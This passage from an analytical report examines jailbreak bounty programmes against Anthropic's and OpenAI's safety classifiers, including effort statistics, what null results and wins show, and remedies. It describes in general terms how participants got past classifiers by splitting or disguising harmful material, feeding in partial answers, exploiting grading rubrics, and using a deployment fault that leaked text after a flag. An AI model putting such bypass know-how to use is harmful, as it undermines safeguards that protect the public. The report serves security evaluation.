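They may matter more in later campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute blocks to estimate that attackers spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against their final, production-grade system. That is 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. It is hard to read and improve on answers at that speed, so scripts probably sent many of the queries. An hour of scripted queries isn't the same as an hour of careful thought, although it may well be a realistic way to attack. Short blocks can also underestimate effort, because they leave out long stretches of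 planning between queries.

The time it took to find each successful attack is even less certain, because in the later campaigns participants had to estimate it themselves. They also had to document how they developed their attack, but nobody could observe the work they did away from the model.

### Help that a real attacker would not get

Participants in Anthropic's contests had advantages over a real attacker. They received feedback from a grader, and Anthropic described the prototype system's architecture to them, so they did not have to work out which component was blocking their attempts.

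In the demo, Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week, so participants could keep refining a method without worrying that a fix would undo their progress. No one cleared all the levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. On a live service, Anthropic could have updated the classifiers as soon as it understood a weakness.

Failed attempts also carry little penalty in a contest. In the prototype programme, triggering the classifiers three times was one of the criteria for counting as an active participant. Outside a contest, an OpenAI user who repeatedly seeks dangerous biological help may face a review, tighter restrictions or a ban. How much this slows a real attacker depends on how easily they can open new accounts, which the contests don't measure.

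It is unclear from OpenAI's notices whether its bounty participants get feedback from a grader or a description of the safeguards. OpenAI gave its hired testers more information. For GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access and also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours.

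That is much faster than the 100 hours reported for the jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier. The comparison is rough, since the companies, safeguards and subjects all differ, and UK AISI's testers are unusually skilled. Still, the difference suggests that a few experts with good information can get further than a much larger group without it.

Other differences make the contest harder than a real attack. A real attacker has no deadline and can ask only the questions they need answered. They can also combine several methods and use whatever other people have posted online. Participants under a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to share findings outside their team, so each team may have to rediscover what another has already learned. A well-funded group could also spend far more on an attack than any prize offered so far. I would therefore be wary of treating a contest as a worst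 case, even one that gives participants a lot of help.

### What each company has published

For the prototype programme, Anthropic published the total payout, the number of reports, how many questions each report answered and the success rate on each question. It also published extracts from two submissions that scored well without being very useful. For the demo, it named the winners, gave the number of people who passed each level and described the successful strategies in general terms. For its later private campaigns, it published the number of high-risk vulnerabilities and how long participants took to find them.

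Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's account, because everyone who wrote the later paper works there and nobody else can inspect the full set of prompts. But the company has published enough detail for outsiders to dispute that account. For example, the public knows how participants exploited Anthropic's rubrics only because the company described it.

In its first three notices, OpenAI states that its non-disclosure agreement covers findings and communications as well as prompts and completions. Taken literally, this could bar a participant from disclosing even that they had tried for a month and failed.

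None of OpenAI's four bounty notices reports an outcome. Results are also hard to find in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, because of their timing. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card at launch, before it invited people to attack the model. The GPT-5.5 card announces that model's bounty, which aims to find out whether a reproducible universal jailbreak exists after deployment and, if so, to fix it quickly.

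The GPT-5.6 card is dated 9 July 2026, more than two weeks before the GPT-5.5 round was due to end. Its jailbreak testing sections give results from OpenAI's automated search, the four private organisations and UK AISI, but none from a bounty. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI summarises its internal and external jailbreak testing and mentions checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Some of those may have come from bounty participants, but OpenAI does not list them separately.

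Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether anyone has won, how many people took part, how long they worked, how many questions the best attack got answered or whether OpenAI made any partial awards. A participant may have spoken publicly, though the agreement gives them a strong reason not to.

Without those facts, even the changes that OpenAI has announced are hard to interpret. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won and it wanted stronger attackers, because someone had won and it wanted to find the next weakness quickly, or because the old sum had drawn too few applicants. These explanations would have very different implications for the strength of the safeguards.

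### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep much of this material private. Anyone can copy a working universal jailbreak, which may take the developer some time to fix and might also work on another company's model. A full transcript would contain the information that the safeguards exist to protect, and even a breakdown of results by question could show attackers which topics the developer guards least well. Questions can also be more realistic if they are kept secret.

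These arguments apply mainly to methods, questions and answers. They apply much less to the fact that someone won, especially once the developer has fixed the problem. Announcing a win would tell attackers little that might encourage them, because OpenAI already states in the GPT-5.6 card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

OpenAI has also published unfavourable results from other tests without explaining how to repeat them. It disclosed that UK AISI had successfully attacked GPT-5.6 and expected further testing to find similar attacks. For GPT-5.5, it reported that persistent experts could get the model itself to produce biological content it should have withheld, but that the full set of launch safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks they had found. Outside evaluators can also publish their own findings. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers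 the model's biological capabilities, which SecureBio tested with OpenAI's system-level biological filters turned off.

OpenAI could do much the same for its bounties. After each round, it could publish the number of active participants, their estimated hours, the most questions any one attack answered, and whether it has fixed that attack. None of this would reveal a question or a prompt. If OpenAI thinks even the number of questions answered could help attackers, it could wait to publish it until the fix is in place.

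## What it shows when nobody finds a universal jailbreak

A null result is a challenge that ends without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has published three: one for the prototype classifiers of 2024, and two for later systems. For one of those later systems, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that the participants had missed. So a null result clearly doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. It can still put a rough lower limit on how much work people like the participants need to find one. (OpenAI's silence about its bounties shouldn't count as a null result.)

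### The prototype programme

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and sent Sharma and colleagues 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in half detail. Because a real attacker could combine several methods, the team also pooled each participant's reports. Even then, nobody got more than six questions answered in full detail.

The most successful reports didn't rely on the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. This may be the programme's most solid finding, because participants had good reason to try published methods first. It suggests that the prototype stopped attacks a person could copy from the internet.

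One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to the error in the deployment code. Sharma and colleagues exclude it from the result because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker wouldn't care which component failed. The null result therefore applies to the classifiers and not to the complete system that participants attacked.

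The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be unacceptable in a product. A classifier this strict will block some attacks that a usable one would let through. The team later built a version for the same subject matter that refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the programme's recorded prompts than the prototype had. But participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and they never got to adapt to the new version. When Anthropic let people attack a more usable system in the public demo of February 2025, a team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

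Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the partial successes would mean for a real attacker. They model a harmful project as a series of steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure based on their most successful participant, and otherwise gets partial information. In this model, the safeguards reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for projects with many steps. If a project needed a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could concentrate on the steps where the jailbreak had failed, or look up those answers elsewhere.

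### The four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues report results for four systems, all much closer to being deployable. Each refused less than 0.1% of production traffic. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (at least six of the eight questions answered) in each system. The 95% intervals are this report's calculations, as are the statistics in the rest of this section unless credited to a source.

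| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | None |
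| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | None |

The rate fell by a factor of almost four from the first system to the last, and participants stopped finding universal jailbreaks. This may not reflect steady progress, because the counts are small and the production-grade system received the fewest queries of the four.

The discovery times are harder to interpret. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no other system had a minimum this high. However, the minimum tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities. If every system's discovery times came from the same exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take a little over two hours on average. The production-grade system would then probably look better than the oldest one by this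 measure even if its vulnerabilities were no harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing, so they mainly report the rate per query.

The 27 hours for the oldest system are also not directly comparable to the 1,736 hours that participants spent on the newest one without finding a universal jailbreak. The 27 hours cover only the time that successful attackers reported for their own work, while the 1,736 hours include the time of everyone who tried and failed.

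### How much work a null result rules out

Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour of work. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then *e* to the power −*rT*, which is about 5% when *rT* equals 3. After *T* hours without success, we can therefore rule out any rate above 3/*T* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

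For the production-grade system, *T* is 1,736 hours, so the null result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 579 hours, which is a little over three months of full-time work for one person or about a month for a team of three or four. For the prototype, the limit is one per 1,573 hours at the mean estimate of effort and one per 1,081 hours at the low end of the 90% interval (3,242 hours).

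Each programme's chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak depends on how much work it takes, on average, to find one.

| Average work per universal jailbreak | Chance of finding one in 1,736 hours (production-grade) | Chance of finding one in 4,720 hours (prototype) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 hours | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 82% | 99% |
| 2,000 hours | 58% | 91% |
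| 5,000 hours | 29% | 61% |
| 10,000 hours | 16% | 38% |

The production-grade programme would almost certainly have caught a jailbreak that takes participants 100 hours to find. It would probably have missed one that takes 5,000 hours, which a well-funded group could pay for. Ruling out a rate of one success per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without a success, about 17 times the effort that went into this programme.

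The apparent improvement between systems could be due to chance. The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the counts directly. Participants found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, and the newest system received 22% of the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 would have a 22% chance of belonging to the newest one, and we would see a difference at least this favourable to it (one vulnerability or none) about 15% of the time.

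The evidence on universal jailbreaks is weaker still. Participants found four in the oldest system and none in the newest. If the two were equally vulnerable, all four would be found in the oldest about 37% of the time, because it received many more queries.

Combining the three newer systems, which all evaluate the answer together with the prompt, gives a stronger comparison. Participants found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in them over 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. The one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.045. This result should be given somewhat less weight because the idea of combining the systems came after the counts were known. But it suggests that the newer designs as a group are harder to beat than the old one. There is very little evidence that the final version is better than the two before it.

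### Attempts are not independent, and attackers are not alike

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that attackers are equally skilled throughout. Both assumptions are false, and they mostly make the results look more certain than they are.

A script can send a thousand variations on an idea that was never going to work. All of them count as queries, but they provide little more evidence than the first few. One successful idea can also produce several reports, so 13 vulnerabilities may reflect fewer than 13 distinct weaknesses. Both kinds of repetition make the true intervals wider than those in the table.

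Differences in skill matter even more. If only 5% of the 1,736 hours came from people who could realistically find a universal jailbreak in the production-grade system, about 87 hours would be relevant. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in that time would rule out only rates above one per 29 hours of skilled work. The 5% is made up, but we can't learn the true figure from a null result.

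The constant rate also doesn't account for attackers learning from their failures, which probably makes someone's hundredth hour on a system more productive than their first. Active participants in the prototype programme spent about 26 hours each on average, while the only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took one person 100 hours. If a jailbreak needs 100 hours of continuous learning by one person or team, a hundred people who each stop after 26 hours may never find it, even though they work 2,600 hours in total.

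The query counts leave out users with a refusal rate of 5% or less, and that rate depends partly on the classifier. A classifier that catches more attacks will push more users over 5%, which adds queries to the total and lowers the vulnerability rate. The cutoff could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely gets caught. These effects may be small, but they favour the stronger classifier.

A null result also goes out of date. Some participants in the prototype programme used other language models to help develop their attacks, and those models have improved a lot since 2024, so finding a jailbreak could take fewer hours even if the safeguards stay the same.

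### The jailbreaks that the bounty missed

The two-stage system shows that these problems are real. Participants sent it 569,000 queries, almost three times as many as the production-grade system received, and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this would rule out a rate above one universal jailbreak per 190,000 queries. But experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks outside the bounty.

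Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours or queries the experts needed, so we can't tell whether they were much more efficient or just kept going for longer. The limit of one per 190,000 queries may be correct for bounty participants, but it didn't hold for people with different skills and tools.

This shows that a null result doesn't prove that universal jailbreaks don't exist. It also makes the null result for the production-grade system less reassuring. That system got about a third as many queries from a similar programme, and its published robustness results come from the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, its American counterpart US CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but don't report results for each organisation. A developer citing the bounty would make a much better case by also reporting how long experts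 had tried and what they found.

### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Security researchers were arguing about contests like these long before language models existed. In the 1990s, companies often offered a prize to anyone who could break their encryption or firewall, and presented an unclaimed prize as a sign that the product was secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) called such contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security" in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests", published in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*.

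Schneier argued that most contests have unfair rules. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they take partial weaknesses seriously. Contest organisers may hide how the system works and count only a complete break as a win. He gives the example of FEAL, an encryption algorithm whose designers published an encrypted file in the mid-1980s and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, although the algorithm was badly flawed and cryptographers repeatedly broke it by other means.

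Anthropic's programmes do fairly well against this objection. In the prototype programme, the company described the system's architecture to participants, let them use any technique and paid for partial successes. It also published counts of high-risk vulnerabilities, which gave readers evidence of partial weaknesses. Participants still had to attack the system from outside, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method for security reasons. Schneier would want more openness, but a good cipher stays secure after its designer publishes it, and nobody has shown that classifiers do.

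OpenAI's bounties look more like the contests he criticised, because someone could find a serious weakness and still fail to meet the strict conditions for the main reward.

Schneier also objected that nobody controls how much analysis a contest gets. If ten people spend 100 hours each, he asked, does that count as 1,000 hours, or did they all try the same things? AI developers can partly answer this, because every attempt goes through their servers. Anthropic can estimate hours and count queries, which the sponsor of a 1990s encryption contest usually couldn't do. It could also measure how similar the attempts were. Sharma and colleagues report from their survey that participants used a wide range of techniques, but this doesn't show how much effort was duplicated.

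His remaining objection was that prizes rarely attract the best people. He valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize would pay for two weeks of work. At that rate, without adjusting for inflation, Anthropic's $35,000 would pay for seven weeks, but only if the participant wins.

A contest can also miss a success because the person who succeeded doesn't report it. Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who can steal a book from his house. A burglar might get in, look around and decide to come back when there is something more valuable to take. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to his essay on the Cypherpunks mailing list, raised as a separate objection that some capable entrants will wait until the product ships before using what they have learned.

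AI developers can partly guard against participants holding back what they find by grading every answer in the bounty logs, including those that nobody submitted. This would catch a participant who tested a complete attack and didn't report it. It wouldn't catch someone who learned during the bounty how the classifiers behave and finished the attack later from an ordinary account.

Schneier thought that trust in a system should depend on how much analysis it has received. People trust the best-known ciphers because experts have studied them for years or decades. This standard is hard to apply to classifiers because developers keep changing them. Cunningham and colleagues describe four systems in a single paper, and months of attacks on one provide only limited evidence about the next. A classifier system may never stay the same long enough to earn the trust that an old cipher has.

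### What would count as a severe test

Schneier's essay gives good reasons to distrust an unclaimed prize, but no way to judge how much evidence a particular contest offers. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo offers an idea that helps in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Her minimal rule is that data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding flaws in the claim, which she calls "bad evidence, no test". She also defends a positive version, in which a claim gains support when it survives a test that was highly capable of finding flaws.

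In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) say that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Severity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same result can be strong evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for an ambitious one.

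They illustrate this with a character called Ms Rosy, who reads too much into a negative result. Suppose a test checks whether a true average is above 12, and any sample average over 12.4 counts as a significant increase. The sample average is 12.3, so the test finds no significant increase, and Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But a true average of 12.1 would produce a sample average of 12.3 or lower 84% of the time, so a true average slightly above 12.1 could easily have produced this result too. Her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The claim that the true average is at most 13 passes with a severity of 0.9997, because a true average above 13 would almost certainly have produced a larger sample average.

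The percentages in the table of discovery chances can also be read as severities, if we accept the assumptions behind them. The production-grade programme tested the claim "participants need more than 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak" with a severity of 0.97. For "more than 5,000 hours", the severity is only 0.29. The claim that no universal jailbreak exists was tested even less severely, because the programme would almost always miss one that was hard enough to find. By the rule of three, the claim that passes with a severity of 0.95 is "more than 579 hours".

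A test's severity also depends on whether it can detect what it is supposed to detect. Mayo gives the example of weighing herself on three scales after a trip. All three show a gain, and all three correctly weigh books of known weight. It would be very strange if the scales were accurate for the books but all wrong about her weight.

We can check a bounty similarly, by asking whether participants find known universal jailbreaks. Three of the four later systems definitely had some, and participants found them in two. Three cases are far too few to give a reliable detection rate, and two in three is probably too high, since we know about some of these jailbreaks only because participants found them during the bounty. Even a two-thirds detection rate should limit how much a null result changes anyone's mind. At that rate, someone who was 95% sure beforehand that the production-grade system had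 a universal jailbreak should still be about 86% sure after the null result.

Mayo would keep that calculation separate from severity, because she distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well someone has tested it. Both are useful here, because the 86% reflects the fact that almost every system of this kind has had universal jailbreaks, and the severity figures measure how hard people looked for them in this one.

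Mayo (2025) also warns against choosing the most favourable result afterwards, because researchers with a lot of flexibility can easily find an impressive-looking effect that isn't real. A developer could report the vulnerability rate, the average discovery time, the minimum discovery time or the number of universal jailbreaks, and these measures can lead to different conclusions. For example, the two-stage system had about the same vulnerability rate as the exchange classifier, but a lower average discovery time.

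Developers can also get a null result by running small campaigns until one finds nothing. If participants found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the oldest system, a campaign of 198,000 queries would find none about a third of the time. A developer that made no progress could therefore expect a null result by about its third campaign. Anthropic doesn't appear to have done this, and it published the two campaigns in which participants succeeded as well as the two in which they didn't. But a reader who sees only one null result should ask how many other campaigns there were and whether the developer fixed the length of this one in advance.

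### The developers' best reply

A developer can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still defend the bounties. Cunningham and colleagues state that no defence is perfectly robust, so it would be unfair to hold them to a standard of proof. Another reply to Schneier's essay pointed out that a company sponsoring a contest has its own strong interest in measuring the state of the art. On this view, bounties are meant to show what current attackers can do and whether the latest system makes their work harder. Measurements of attackers' effort and comparisons between versions provide evidence about both.

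This reply is mostly right. The programmes weren't "bad evidence, no test" in Mayo's sense, because participants had money to gain by breaking the safeguards and sometimes succeeded. The null results are good evidence that most people with ordinary jailbreaking skills and a few dozen hours would fail against these systems, and the main concern behind the bounties is people without much expertise. We can infer much less about experts with automated tools, or about a non-expert who gets a finished jailbreak from an expert.

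Anthropic tested its systems one after another, while the questions, rewards and participants' experience also changed. It could compare versions much better by randomly assigning participants to the old system or the new one, with the same questions and prizes for both. If participants broke the old system as often as before but failed against the new one, a lack of skill or motivation would no longer plausibly explain the failure.

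Such a comparison would need more queries than the production-grade system received. If participants had sent it 695,000 queries, as many as the oldest system received, and had kept finding high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split of 13 in the oldest system and four in the production-grade one would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. So a campaign three or four times as large could have produced fairly strong evidence of improvement instead of a suggestive difference, at least against the kind of people who enter bounties.

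## What it shows when someone finds one

One working universal jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail across a whole list of questions, a possibility that no number of failed attempts could have ruled out. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would fail in real use, or whether the answers would have helped anyone. Anthropic's public demo of February 2025 produced the best-documented example so far.

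### The February 2025 demo

The demo opened on 3 February. The same day, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* described the challenge as using one jailbreak to beat all eight levels. It also mentioned a user interface bug that let some participants move through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic's results post doesn't mention this bug, so the 339 people it counts as having passed at least one question may include a few who used it.

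The 13,960 people who tried the demo held more than 800,000 chats. Of those people, 339 accounted for over 300,000 of the chats, in about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on days six and seven, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

According to The Decoder (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet. Four days later, Anthropic announced that one of the four successful participants had done so. Leike's post already gave totals of about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours, so the final figures may leave out some of the last day's work.

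A short challenge can look much more reassuring than a slightly longer one. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported another null result. All four successes came in the last two days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they had fallen at random over the seven days, the chance of this would be under 1%, or under 3% counting only from the third day, when Anthropic announced the prizes. Participants probably needed several days to learn how the classifiers behaved, and the prizes may have attracted stronger participants partway through.

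### How Anthropic told the four apart

According to HackerOne, two of the four participants used several separate jailbreaks, so their methods weren't universal. The participant with the borderline method adapted it for some questions and fed parts of the answer into the prompt to pass the last one.

Feeding in parts of the answer seems like the more serious problem. A participant who can do this already has some of the knowledge the safeguards protect, which a non-expert would lack. Supplying parts of the answer may also raise the grade unfairly, because the model can match some of the unguarded answer by repeating what the participant gave it.

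Anthropic set part of this line in advance. The goal of a single jailbreak was public on the first day, and HackerOne had posted the conditions for the prizes by the third, when nobody had yet passed all eight questions. When Anthropic ruled that two of the methods weren't universal, it cited criteria from the contest guidelines.

The borderline verdict looks more like a judgement made afterwards. Anthropic's post cites no limit on how much a method may change between questions, and it presents the verdict as the company's own view. A more lenient judge would have counted two universal jailbreaks, which would have changed the headline result. The $20,000 prize may also have depended on the verdict, since the post doesn't say which of the two entrants finished first.

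A developer that judges its own contest has an interest in counting few universal jailbreaks. Anthropic handled this fairly well by reporting all four successes and explaining the borderline case, so readers can apply their own standard. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal still matters in public arguments about Anthropic's models. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, one of its later models.

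All four participants got answers to all eight questions, which would be enough for someone who wanted only those answers. Whether a jailbreak is universal matters for questions outside the test, because a single method that worked on all eight is more likely to work on a new question than a collection of methods that each worked on one or two. A developer should therefore report both how many attacks got every answer and how many did so with one method.

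### What a break proves

A verified win proves that a jailbreak exists for the tested version of the safeguards and shows roughly how much effort it took to find. The proof that one exists holds even if the other participants were unskilled or duplicated each other's work, which are the main weaknesses of a null result. But it does depend on the grading. Participants in the prototype programme had scored well with answers of little use, so someone should read the winning answers before the developer announces a break.

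The effort required is harder to estimate. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If such finds occur randomly at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one per 660 hours to one per 150,000 hours. For attacks that got all eight answers by any means, it runs from one per 360 hours to one per 3,400. The timing of the successes suggests that the rate wasn't constant, so even these wide intervals are rough. Anthropic hasn't published how many hours the winners worked.

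These figures also describe only the cost of finding a method, which is far higher than the cost of copying one.

We also can't turn the demo's success rate into the chance that a real attacker would succeed. The four successes are 1.2% of the 339 people who passed at least one question, but 0.03% of everyone who tried. Real attackers may be more determined than either group, but they would lack the advantages that the contest gave its participants. A contest can't measure how many such attackers there are or how well they would do.

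### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbroken model can give a long, detailed answer that is wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were early to suggest that jailbreaks generally damage a model's abilities. To separate ability from willingness, they proposed giving jailbroken versions of forbidden questions to a model that would answer them without a jailbreak, and jailbroken versions of harmless questions to an ordinary model. They found that jailbreaks that made models more willing to answer also made them less able to answer well.

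This loss is difficult to measure directly on harmful questions, because judging a weapon design takes expertise and graders also need to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse these questions, jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

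They also reworded some maths problems to include dangerous-sounding terms, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. The rewording might have confused the model, so they kept only the problems it could still solve when harmless fantasy terms replaced the dangerous ones.

Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (accuracy without refusal training or instructions − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without them

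Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. Across eight types of attack, the loss of accuracy (the "jailbreak tax") ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that got past refusals about equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues found a similar spread with two attacks that could get past Anthropic's older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second, relative drops of 56% and 34%. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. The model therefore kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack, but almost half under the second.

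The difference matters because attackers can choose between methods. If every jailbreak made the model lose more than half its accuracy, a developer could treat that loss as an extra layer of protection. But the loss depends heavily on the attack, and the next jailbreak might barely reduce accuracy. The average loss across known jailbreaks could therefore make a developer overconfident. Developers should pay more attention to the method that reduces accuracy least while still getting past the safeguards.

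In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 15 of them from the company's bug bounty, on five Claude models. They used five sets of harmless science questions, most of them about biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible before answering. Even jailbroken, it did better on every test than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

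Losses of this size still compound over a long process. In the earlier ten-step example, 90% accuracy at each step gives a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A 33.1% loss at each step reduces that chance to 0.6%, which would stop almost anyone who couldn't spot the mistakes. A 7.7% loss reduces it only to 16%.

The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that relied mostly on recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests to compare. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 carrying out a task as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The loss may therefore still hinder attackers on long, practical tasks.

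However, the strongest attack they tested, an automated one that regularly got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, lowered Opus 4.6's performance on the science questions by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for advanced models, which are developers' structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse. They studied only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Anthropic's current classifiers also now stop most of their jailbreaks. But one strong attack that barely worsens the answers is enough to support their conclusion.

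Bounty graders would miss part of this loss of accuracy, because an answer that covers the right topics can pass Anthropic's published rubric method even if its quantities are wrong. A developer could learn more by testing each winning jailbreak on harmless science questions, and could then publish the drop in accuracy. This test would be inexpensive, and nobody would have to judge dangerous answers.

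### Finding, fixing and retesting

After a successful jailbreak, the developer can block the particular prompts that worked or change the design to make a whole class of attacks harder. Cunningham and colleagues took the second approach. In further testing of the older classifiers, they found that attackers could split up or disguise harmful material so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the input or only the output. They introduced the exchange classifier, which checks the output together with the input, to prevent this.

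Some of the demo's successful methods also relied on disguise, but Cunningham and colleagues don't credit the demo with revealing the weakness. They don't say whether its winning jailbreak still works after the fix.

They then opened the new system to fresh attacks. They report that it had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the older one, although their printed rates (0.00885 per thousand queries for the new system and 0.01871 for the older one) give a ratio of 2.1.

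This discrepancy is trivial compared with the uncertainty from having only two vulnerabilities in the new system. If the systems were equally vulnerable, a split of 13 to 2, or one even more favourable to the new system, would occur about a quarter of the time. The retest alone is therefore weaker evidence for the redesign than the combined result for all three newer systems.

The exchange classifier achieved this improvement while refusing fewer ordinary requests. It refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older system. It needed about 50% more computation than the older system, but the final version needed less than 4% of the older system's computation.

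Another problem with the comparison is that the older classifiers protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the new one protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They may well be right, but a more capable model is often better at following a complicated jailbreak, and its unguarded answers may set a higher pass mark. These effects push in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

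Developers can also test a fix by replaying old attacks. Cunningham and colleagues did this with some of their later classifiers, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teamers. None of these people's work had been used to train the classifiers, so a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising attacks it had already seen. Replays are fast and make comparisons easy, but the recorded attackers can't respond to the new defence. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can produce safeguards that fit a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming as well.

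At best, the redesign had made universal jailbreaks harder to find, since one participant in the human testing still found one. A fix can block an existing method and still allow another, so each result, whether or not someone finds a jailbreak, applies only to the version tested.

Much of the work of finding and fixing jailbreaks happens outside the bounties. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes finding attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, reporting them, and working with the companies on fixes. When a system improves after a bounty, hired experts may therefore have contributed as much as the participants.

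### A jailbreak that was a deployment fault

Sharma and colleagues found that the deployment fault behind the prototype programme's apparent universal jailbreak let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success here, because the classifier had raised the flag. Attacking the complete system exposed the fault, because participants received whatever text it let through. This is a strong reason to run a bounty on the same software that customers will use. On a separate copy, participants may find faults that customers would never encounter, or miss faults in the real product.

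Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the infrastructure around their classifiers created effective jailbreaks during development and red teaming, and they now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. They recommend testing the system from end to end, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the surrounding software doesn't act on its output.

The interface bug in the February 2025 demo was less serious because it let people skip levels without getting any forbidden answers. It threatened the contest's results more than the model's safety, as did the prototype programme's weak rubrics. Both still matter to anyone who relies on the results, because faults in a contest can create false wins or hide real ones.

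### How far these finds count as discovery

All of these finds, including the deployment fault and the attacks on the older classifiers, were routes to known harms. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen the general type of attack and had trained the input classifier to block requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the question. Some participants and testers still got around the classifier, which showed that this training wasn't enough.

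The bounties can therefore discover routes, and sometimes faults that matter beyond the target questions. Software that keeps sending text after a flag would weaken protection on every subject the output classifier covers, so fixing it could let Anthropic prevent harms outside its ten questions.

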